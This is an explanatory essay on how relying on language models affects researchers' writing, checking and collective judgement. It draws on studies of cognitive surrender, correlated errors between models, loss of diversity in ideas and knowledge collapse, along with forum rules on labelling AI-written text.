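Nanda could reasonably reply that most of these participants used a different method from his. Readers rated 20 traits on 100-point scales, and the average change was 10.5 points when the model started from a bare rating, but about 5 or 6 when it started from a full paragraph. Dictating a complete draft may therefore avoid about half of the change. The participants also had no colleagues who would later question them. Their own paragraphs may not have fully conveyed their views, since about half of those who preferred the AI version said that it reflected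 their opinion better. Careful authors can probably vouch for such text honestly, but the experiment suggests that an author's satisfaction with it is poor evidence that they were careful.

### The rules of two forums

LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, adopted new rules on AI-assisted text in March 2026. It had previously asked authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of such text, verify its contents and avoid typical AI-assistant style. The moderators found that this guideline amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on others. The rules are more permissive on EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

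| | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| What authors must label | Text that a model wrote or substantially edited, even if a person revised it afterwards | AI-generated text, if it makes up more than 10% of a post |
| What they need not label | Light edits, code, and a person's own text about things found with a model's help | AI-generated text up to that limit |
| Form of the label | A marked block around the passage, naming the model | A note at the top of the post |
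| Enforcement | Automatic rejection of posts whose unmarked text scores too high on an AI detector | Moderators may use readers' votes when deciding whether to remove AI-generated content |

The difference matters most for mixed text. If a model wrote 150 words of a 1,000-word post, LessWrong's blocks show readers which 150, while the EA Forum's note tells them only that the post contains some model-written text. If the author and model have repeatedly rewritten each other's sentences, a note is still easy to add, but a block has to cover everything. Several LessWrong users objected that this puts careful collaboration and unread output under the same label, which readers will learn to skip. Others complained that they had missed the blocks, which looked too much like ordinary text.

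Another objection is that LessWrong's written rule differs from the one it enforces. Nanda read the written definition as covering several of his most popular posts. Moderators answered that those posts were fine, partly because the detector had given them a score of zero. But a detector measures how a text reads, and the rule is meant to ensure that authors stand behind what they publish. Someone who gets a model to imitate her style might pass without believing what the text says. An honest author who marks her text as model-written may also lose readers. Critics also worry about false accusations and about people writing in a second language.

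Some writers reject disclosure because they see a model as a tool like a word processor, and hold the author responsible for the text whatever tool she used. This would be convincing if authors always checked the results. Readers of 80 pages of calculations would want to know if the author had used a calculator that sometimes gave wrong answers, even if she had promised to check its answers. Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* instead proposes that people must improve AI-written text before posting it, unless they present it as a sample of AI writing. This rule would allow good collaboration with AI, but moderators would have to judge the quality of every text, and LessWrong already receives many polished but weak posts from new users every day.

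### Whether such rules work

Nobody seems to have tested whether either forum's rules make posts more accurate or authors more honest. The closest evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, the conference forbids reviewers to generate their reviews with AI, and senior researchers in the field can see who wrote each review. A detector nevertheless classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated. Among papers with one AI-generated review and one human-written review, the AI-generated reviews gave scores about one point higher on average.

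The detector makes some mistakes, though it rarely flags human writing. The figure shows that a ban does not ensure compliance, even among experts with reputations to protect. The ban may still have reduced violations, but there is no comparable figure for a conference without one. LessWrong's automatic rejection may work better than a ban that relies on trust, but it may also lead authors to disguise their text.

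Even if everyone followed LessWrong's rule, it would not prevent errors in research done with models, because it covers wording and requires no label when a person writes up what a model found. The site's moderators featured a post about solar storms whose author had used models for research. A user later reported that an expert had judged most of its plasma physics wrong. A moderator who had defended the post then tentatively accepted that it contained more errors than he would have wanted, though he still thought its main point was sound.

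### Keeping the draft one's own

The software developer Simon Willison lets models proofread his blog, but not write anything that expresses an opinion or uses the word "I" (Willison, 2026). A model may update the documentation for his code, but he removes any reasons it gives for his design choices, because it has made them up. A researcher could apply the same rule to a paper. She could let a model describe the columns of a dataset, but write for herself why she excluded 40 participants and what she thinks the result means.

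When a researcher writes her own text, asking a model for comments is safer than asking it for a revised version. In *Don't let LLMs write for you*, Mills (2026) describes asking Claude for comments on an abstract. Claude raised two minor points, and Mills agreed with one and fixed it in his own words. This takes longer than pasting in a new version, but the author judges every change. If the researcher lets a model edit directly, she should check the two versions against each other word by word, especially comparisons, qualifiers such as "perhaps" and statements about who did what.

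Dictating suits people who think better aloud, if they speak a full draft and keep the transcript to compare with the final text. People who struggle to write in English can similarly draft in their own language and ask for a translation, which leaves fewer decisions to the model than notes would. Neither method has been properly tested. People often skip these steps because of deadlines, even for urgent policy memos, but critics of AI drafting doubt that it saves much time without lowering quality.

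Warnings did not protect people in the autocomplete experiments, so a researcher should not count on noticing when suggestions influence her. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that Mor Naaman, one of the researchers who ran the experiments, turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. A researcher can do the same by switching off automatic suggestions and writing a few sentences on what she concludes and how sure she is. If she sounds more confident in the finished paper, she should be able to name the evidence that made her more confident.

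## Checking the output

Almost all advice about language models includes verifying the output, and 80% of the researchers in the Oxford survey say they always do. The advice is sound but incomplete. Checking takes time, often requires the skill that the researcher handed over to the model, and seems least necessary when the output looks good.

Suppose a task would take a researcher an hour, and she can use the model's output with probability *a*. If she does the task herself whenever the output fails, the model saves her time on average only if prompting and checking take less than 60 × *a* minutes. That gives her 54 minutes if the model succeeds 90% of the time, and 30 if it succeeds half the time. Solving an equation can take all afternoon, but checking the solution by substituting it back in takes a minute. A literature review is much harder to check, since the only thorough way to find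 out what it missed is to search again. When checking takes about as long as the work, people who wanted to save time will be tempted to skip it.

Lack of skill is a separate obstacle to checking. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students retained less mathematics when they used generative AI, a decline that calculators and search engines did not cause. A student who never learned to set up a problem can check the arithmetic in a model's solution but not whether it solves the right problem. She may also have no reason to suspect an error. People normally start checking when something feels difficult, and according to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent answers weaken that feeling, especially for novices.

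### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting a model's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny *cognitive surrender*. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, which they define more narrowly than usual as handing over a limited part of a task while staying in charge of the rest.

In three experiments, people solved seven short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

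In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a GPT-4o assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half of the problems. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

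The last figure exaggerates how often the assistant misled people. People working alone also got more than half of their answers wrong, and many of those wrong answers were presumably the same tempting one. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

The assistant also made people more confident, with an average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone. Confidence was not significantly lower among those who had received more wrong answers. If the assistant was right on half of the problems, people who had it solved about 51% overall. That was only about 5 points more than people working alone, while their confidence was 12 points higher.

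The second experiment added a limit of 30 seconds per problem, which lowered accuracy whether the assistant was right or wrong. In the third, Shaw and Nave tried to get people to check the assistant's answers. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in a group without bonuses or feedback. But they still solved only 45.5% of the problems on which the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it. These participants received both bonuses and feedback, so either could have caused the improvement. Researchers usually care about being right, but they rarely get such immediate feedback on their mistakes.

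Shaw and Nave rigged the assistant to fail on about half of the problems. An ordinary model would fail on far fewer, so their results are a poor guide to how often current models mislead people. They also acknowledge that following a reliable model can be a sensible policy. But most people who received a wrong answer from the assistant accepted it, even though anyone could have exposed the one about the bat and ball with a line of arithmetic.

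### Judging an answer by reading it

A reader who does not know the answer to a question can only judge a model's reply by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Chatbots do not normally display these probabilities.

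In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

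People judged the model's answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's confidence, for example when a low-confidence explanation began with "I am not sure". But they did not answer more questions correctly, because few knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When people changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's original answer was right 39% of the time.

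Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and deliberately included many questions on which these models had low confidence. Current models are right much more often, so trusting them is more reasonable, but that does not make their remaining errors easier to spot. Rereading an answer is probably still a very weak check for someone who doesn't know the subject.

### Misjudging one's own performance

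People also misjudge how well they have done with a model's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people attempt 20 logic problems from the admission test for US law schools, consulting ChatGPT at least once on each. On average they solved 13 and thought they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of people without AI had averaged 9.5, so ChatGPT did improve scores, but on its own it averaged 13.7. People who knew more about AI overestimated themselves slightly more. The pattern held in a second study that paid participants for accurate estimates. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a summary from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per question.

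Experts can make a similar mistake about how much time they save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

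These programmers misjudged how much AI helped, even though their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). Checking and repair explain part of the lost time, since the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. In a follow-up by METR (2026) that began in August 2025, ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but the true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. A participant in the first trial also describes holding back important or daunting tasks in *I was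 one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, so the first estimate may be too pessimistic as well.

Without better measurements, it is hard to know whether people now judge their gains from AI more accurately. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a later METR report in which staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. The company's models were improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, but this doesn't refute the staff's estimate, because benchmark progress and staff productivity are different quantities.

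People may use AI more than they expect to. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use it on 33% of tasks but used it on 47%, with no detectable saving in time or effort. A researcher who wants to know whether a model saves her time can copy METR's method on a small scale. She lists 20 similar tasks, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to use the model, and records how long each takes, including checking and later corrections. With 20 tasks she can detect only a large difference, but the result is still better evidence than her impression.

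### How much a sample can show

When a model produces a lot of output, people can check only a sample of it. Suppose a model has sorted 5,000 survey responses into categories, and a sociologist checks 30 at random and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no mistakes is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 9.5%. At 95% confidence, she can therefore rule out only error rates above roughly 10%, so the model may still have put nearly 500 responses in the wrong category.

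| Items checked without finding an error | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

When no mistakes are found, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked. If the sociologist finds one mistake among the 30, the limit rises to about 15%.

The calculation assumes that she picks the items at random and recognizes every mistake she sees. If she notices only half of the mistakes, the limit for 30 clean items doubles to 19%. People also tend to check the first page, or the claims that are easiest to look up, and a model may do worse on the rest. It helps if a computer picks the items and she categorizes them herself before she looks at the model's choice.

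Whether a 10% error rate matters depends on what she does with the results. If the mistakes are scattered, they may hardly affect a comparison between two large groups. They would matter a great deal if her main finding concerned a category with only 40 responses. In that case she should read all 40, along with a sample of the other responses in case the model missed some that belong in the category.

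### Asking a second model

A second model can check far more answers than a person can, but it can only catch mistakes that it doesn't make too. Suppose two models each get 5% of answers wrong, and a researcher accepts an answer when both agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of questions. If the second model repeats half of the first model's errors, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, ten times as many. The researcher will not notice these errors if both models give the same wrong answer.

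Among 1,000 answers from the first model, 50 are wrong. The second model would miss only two or three of these if the models' errors were independent, but it misses 25 if it shares half of them. With half the errors shared, an answer both models agree on is about 97.4% likely to be right, compared with 99.7% if errors are independent and 95% for the first model alone. How often real models share errors is a question about pooling judgements in general.

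A researcher can make shared errors less likely by giving the second model the question without the first model's answer, since models often defer to an answer already proposed. Asking the second model to use a different method is also better than asking it for a second opinion. For example, it could run a simulation to check a result that the first model derived with algebra. If the question is ambiguous, however, both models may still misread it in the same way.

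She should also tell readers what kind of check she did. At the top of a note for METR on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, Kwa (2026) says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. A one-sentence statement like this lets readers decide how much the check is worth.

### Rejecting a correct answer

Checking can also go wrong by replacing a correct answer with a false one. In the example with shared errors, the two models disagree on 50 of the 1,000 questions. The first model is wrong on 25 of these and right on the other 25. A researcher who discarded the first model's answer at every disagreement would discard a correct answer half the time.

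When a model's answer differs from an expert's, the expert may be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, with solutions, from theoretical physicists. Many of the physicists had adapted a calculation from one of their own papers, and a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed on several problems, but the physicists rechecked their solutions and found subtle errors. After they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

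Suppose a physicist checks a model's calculations against her own. She gets 90% of such problems right, the model gets 98% right, and their errors are independent. Only the model is right on 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8% of problems, and only she is right on 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8%. When exactly one of them is right, it is the model 84% of the time. When they disagree, she should therefore check both calculations for mistakes, starting with her own.

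This applies to problems with definite answers in a field where the model has a strong record. The team graded only final answers, and a right answer can follow from a bad argument. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also graded the steps in solutions to physics problems. The five models they tested solved between 49% and 68% of the problems that asked them to derive published results. Even with tools, the models still made conceptual errors and left out arguments on problems with altered assumptions. The two studies used different problems and models, so their scores are not comparable, but a researcher who plans to publish a derivation needs to check its steps as well as its final answer.

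### Matching the check to the task

It is best to choose the check before reading the output, because a fluent answer makes checking seem unnecessary. Most research tasks have several parts that need different checks, so a researcher can go through the following steps for each part until one applies.

1. Run it. A program or statistical analysis should first run on data for which she knows the right result. The epidemiology student who adjusts for missing patients could simulate 10,000 patients with a treatment effect that she has chosen, remove patients because of their outcomes, and see whether the code recovers the effect. This would expose the failure that she missed in her sixth study. She should also simulate a treatment with no effect, since some faulty analyses find an effect in anything.

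2. Prove it. For a derivation, she can substitute the solution back into the equation, try a special case with a known answer and confirm that the units match. Some proofs can also go through a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. She still has to read the statement at the top, because the program cannot tell whether it is the statement she meant to prove.

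3. Trace it to a source. A factual claim needs a passage that supports it, from whoever made the observation. If there are too many claims to trace, she can trace the essential ones and draw a random sample of the others. For claims about what a source does *not* contain, or about what nobody has studied, she needs a search of her own.

4. Admit that she cannot check it. This is the honest course where feedback is weak, as it is on whether a research programme is promising and on most strategic questions about transformative AI. She can check the facts and calculations behind a model's judgement on such a question, and a specialist may find a flaw in the reasoning, but agreement from either is only another opinion. If she uses the judgement at all, she should label it as unchecked and see whether her conclusion survives without it.

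The last step, saying "I don't know", may be the hardest with a model at hand. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this effect occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial incentive to be accurate. Before asking the model, a researcher can write down whether she knows the answer and what evidence would change that. If she didn't know and the reply contains no such evidence, her answer is still "I don't know".

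## Pooling judgements shaped by the same models

Groups pool judgements when reviewers score a proposal, forecasters average their probabilities or a field comes to accept a result. Pooling works because people make different mistakes. If 50 analysts estimate the cost of a dam, some will guess too high and others too low, and their average will probably be closer than most of the guesses. But if they all rely on a survey that left out the price of the land, their average will be too low however many analysts there are. A language model that everyone consults can also introduce a shared error that averaging doesn't remove.

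### The effective number of judgements

A short formula gives the number of independent judgements that a set of correlated ones is worth. Suppose n people estimate a quantity, each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). If the errors were independent, it would be σ²/n. The n judgements are therefore worth only as much as

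n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 50 analysts whose errors correlate at 0.3, this is 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 50 / 15.7, or about 3. Adding analysts hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | 5 analysts | 50 analysts | 500 analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

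Moderate reliance on a shared model is enough to produce a correlation of 0.3. Suppose analysts working alone make independent errors, typically of 10%, and the model's typical error is also 10%. If each analyst then gives 60% weight to her own estimate and 40% to the model's, her typical error falls to √(6² + 4²), or 7.2%, because her mistakes and the model's partly cancel. But all the estimates now contain the same error from the model, so they correlate at 4² / (6² + 4²), or 0.31. Averaging removes most of the analysts' own errors but leaves the model's error in place, so the typical error of the average nearly triples, from 1.4% to 4.1%, even though each analyst's own estimate has become more accurate.

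### Whether different models make different mistakes

The analysts could avoid this problem by using different models, if those models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

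Models should be expected to share more errors than random choice would produce, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. It is more worrying that accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, since it misses the mistakes it shares with them.

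More recent tests also find shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap may come from weaker models outvoting better ones. But on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right, so when the vote was wrong, some model had usually given the correct answer.

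*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured average error correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 among 15 leading models on two sets of questions. By the formula, these 15 models are worth about two independent ones. This estimate is too optimistic for the hardest questions. All 15 models were wrong together on about 3% of questions in each set, between 6 and 30 times as often as a standard statistical model predicted from the average correlations. Some of these cases could be mistakes in the answer key, but if they aren't, unanimous agreement among models is weaker evidence than the average correlation suggests.

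The same holds for numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities, and their errors correlated at 0.59, so thirty estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on human forecasters, but the real difference is probably smaller. Two forecasters who both give an event a 60% chance make the same error whatever happens, even if they reached 60% independently. The errors of any competent forecasters will therefore be somewhat correlated, and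 a fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same questions.

Models' shared errors harm a group only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out. The pooled human forecasts later moved towards the models' predictions, but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes, which was enough to explain the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it cannot rule out some influence. The forecasters also had little reason to defer to these models, because their own pooled forecasts were much more accurate. A panel of researchers working outside their specialties might defer more.

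### Similar answers to open questions

Research also involves questions with many good answers, such as what to study next. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and measured how similar the replies were in meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired replies from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

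Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two replies to the same request will be fairly similar because they share a topic and a format. They found that even replies expressing different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7. Similarities above 0.8 were still two to three times as common in the original data as between replies with different ideas, so some of the effect survived this stricter comparison. Newer models also kept using the river, which appeared in 80.5% of 750 new metaphors.

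They also point out that Jiang and colleagues did not ask any people for metaphors. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so the models might reflect how people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Other studies do have a human comparison, and they find that people's answers are more varied. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that models' research ideas covered a substantially narrower range than those of human researchers, across scientific fields and families of models. The models favoured ideas that combine or synthesize existing work. Such ideas may be good, but if everyone in a field proposes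 them, the field will eventually have too little new work to combine.

### Groups that get ideas from a model

The narrow range of a model's suggestions matters less if people change them enough. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, using short stories and hypotheses about imaginary events, such as the stars vanishing one by one. People's sample explanations for the vanishing stars included a passing cloud, energy-stealing aliens and an artist erasing an illusion, while all three of the model's involved dark matter.

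The quality of answers generally rose and their diversity fell as more people used the model. Diversity fell most when people copied the model's answers. It fell less when a person edited the model's draft or the model edited a person's draft, but the answers were still less varied than those of people working alone.

The study measures diversity as the average difference between two answers picked at random, which explains why a group might notice the loss late. If a share x of its members use the model, both answers come from users with probability x². That is 1% of pairs when 10% of members use the model, 25% when half do, and 81% when 90% do. Pairs of one user and one non-user may differ more than before, because the model's ideas are new to the group.

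Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, varied the stage at which people used a language model. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors alone, with ideas from a model, or with a model's help in explaining a metaphor they had already come up with. The metaphors became more alike when the model supplied ideas. When it only helped with explanations, the metaphors were about as varied as those of people working alone, though the explanations became more similar in style.

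Without AI, the non-native speakers produced a more varied set of metaphors than the native speakers, but the difference was no longer detectable when ideas from the model were provided. This is a particular concern for international research, which benefits from people who have learned to think about a problem in different ways.

Individuals still had a reason to use the model's ideas, because judges generally rated the resulting metaphors as more creative. A doctoral student choosing a topic may face a similar conflict: the model's best suggestion might be better than her own, but if 200 other students receive much the same suggestion, the field gets the same idea many times. These experiments used brief creative tasks, so they cannot show whether published science has become narrower.

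One researcher's account of a day spent writing a grant proposal on AI safety illustrates how this might happen. The lead author opened the meeting with ten ideas from ChatGPT and cancelled the planned brainstorming. Anyone who offered a new idea was told the list was settled, and the final document was almost identical to ChatGPT's first reply. According to the researcher, the ideas were years out of date and other teams had already pursued them, but the project got funding. This is an anecdote from someone who opposes using models for brainstorming. A domineering lead author could have done the same with his own list, but a list from ChatGPT might be nearly the same as the one other teams started from.

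### One meaning for a contested term

Models can also make people agree by choosing a definition for them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases in which a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the debate through which people would normally choose. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" screened its catalogue with ChatGPT instead of reviewing each book, so the chatbot's answers determined what counted as a depiction.

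People and institutions settle what words mean all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does so: the same tendency affects a huge number of users, people are more likely to treat the reply as final than as a contribution to a discussion, and there is usually no identifiable author or appeal procedure. They divide the harms into three levels: the user loses a chance to deliberate, the answer hides alternatives and value judgements, and one meaning gradually becomes standard across society.

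In research, ambiguity collapse can make an unclear concept look well defined. Suppose five political scientists classify 100 elections as fair or unfair. Two look mainly at how officials counted the votes, and the other three at whether the opposition could campaign. They disagree about 20 elections, and when they discuss these, they discover that they have been measuring two different things. If each had asked the same model, they might have disagreed about only two elections. The usual measures of agreement between raters would then be very high, and readers would conclude that "fair" has a clear meaning.

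A research team does eventually need a shared definition, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose an interpretation to be useful. The danger is that nobody notices the choice. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues give one reason it might go unnoticed. When a newspaper frames an issue misleadingly, its competitors can object in public, but conversations with a model are private, so users may never learn that thousands of others received the same framing.

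### Knowledge collapse

In all these cases, people still have knowledge of their own to contribute. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that reliance on models could reduce that knowledge. It distinguishes understanding the reasons for a belief from getting the belief from a reliable source. Unless somebody understands the reasons, nobody can produce new knowledge or check what is already believed. The paper warns that an accurate model could remove a person's incentive to understand, and that a community could be left with too few members who can justify what they all believe. Hila proposes guidelines for individuals, norms for institutions and, if necessary, binding rules.

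Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, turn a similar worry into a mathematical model of an economy. It rests on four main assumptions:

- A good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. A doctor needs to understand diseases as well as her patient's symptoms, and the symptoms alone are useless to her.
- Learning produces both kinds at once. The learner benefits from what she finds out about her own situation, but her contribution to general knowledge mostly benefits others, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.
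- AI gives advice about a person's own situation and adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured as the precision with which the community knows the facts everyone needs. In each period it changes according to 1/X′ = 1/(X + ke) + d, where X′ is the next period's stock, e is the effort each person puts into learning, k is how well the community pools what people learn, and d is how fast the world changes. People put in more effort when X is high, because general knowledge makes understanding their own case more useful. They put in less when AI advice is more accurate, because the advice already gives them most of what they would gain from the effort. More accurate AI advice therefore improves decisions today but reduces the stock of general knowledge in later periods.

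Whether the stock of knowledge, X, merely shrinks or disappears depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Let ε be the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. When X is very small, the effort needed to keep it from shrinking is proportional to X², but the effort people choose to make is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is 2, halving X halves their effort but cuts the effort needed to a quarter, so knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, halving X cuts their effort to an eighth, which is less than the quarter needed, so knowledge declines further.

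When ε is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the long-run stock of knowledge without destroying it. Above 4, knowledge declines to nothing if it starts below a tipping point, and if the AI is accurate enough, this happens from any starting point. Even excellent personal advice is then worthless, because nobody has the general knowledge needed to use it.

An ε of 4 means that a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by about a third, a very strong response. Acemoglu and colleagues note that effort varies less where institutions require a minimum of learning, as medical schools do. Doctoral programmes probably have a similar effect, which makes gradual erosion more plausible than collapse in established sciences. As evidence that erosion may have begun, Acemoglu and colleagues cite falling activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions.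 But some of the questions no longer asked on Stack Overflow may have been repeats that added little to anyone's knowledge.

The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is harder to defend, since OpenAI's proof about groups added some. The paper also considers the case where AI generates some knowledge by itself, and general knowledge then no longer falls to zero. According to Stone Center's summary of the research, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), public knowledge still erodes unless AI's contribution is very strong. That may well happen sooner in mathematics, where a program can check a proof, than in fields with weak feedback.

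Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticizes another simplification: the model's generations are identical and never overlap, so no older people teach younger ones. Robbins argues that including them would change the model's main results about stability. These objections weaken the case for the most drastic policy the Stone Center describes, a temporary ban on AI agents followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. The milder conclusion that human knowledge should be pooled better is safer, because better pooling helps in the model whatever the value of ε.

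### When a shared source helps

A shared model can also spread correct information. If the model in the dam example had a typical error of 2% instead of 10%, and the analysts still gave it 40% weight, the error of their average would fall from 1.4% without the model to 1.2% with it. At that weight, the model improves their average as long as its typical error is below about 2.8%. Many textbooks and databases are accurate enough to justify the errors they cause people to share, and current models may be too on well-documented questions. Where feedback is weak, nobody can measure the model's error, so the group cannot tell whether consulting it helped.

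*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of people they know and towards an AI system trained on everyone's beliefs. If the system updates quickly, it learns from beliefs it has just influenced, and no weighting of its training data makes people's beliefs reliably more accurate than they would be without AI. A system that updates slowly can reliably improve accuracy, as can several local systems that each specialize in one topic. Replacing the specialized systems with a single general one makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic. These results are theoretical, but they support keeping specialist databases and review groups even when a general chatbot is more convenient.

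In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups tried to find a hidden word in a game inspired by Semantle, which scores each guess by how close it is in meaning to the hidden word. Groups of people and AI agents did better than groups of only people or only AI. Combining two different models also helped, but less. But the scores let players discard bad guesses, and a group choosing a research programme has no comparable feedback.

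Varying prompts and models restores some diversity, though probably less than users hope. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as asking for a metaphor that avoids clichés. The most effective reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable replies, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing models and personas, together with more back-and-forth over ideas, reduced the loss of diversity. For factual questions, the high correlation between different models' errors suggests that switching models is a much weaker safeguard than consulting a different kind of evidence.

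### Practices for groups

The most useful practice for a group is for everyone to record a view before consulting a model or one another. Dong and Yakura cite two studies in which people kept more original ideas when they thought alone first than when they started with a model. Making an attempt before opening a model also helps individual researchers keep their own skills.

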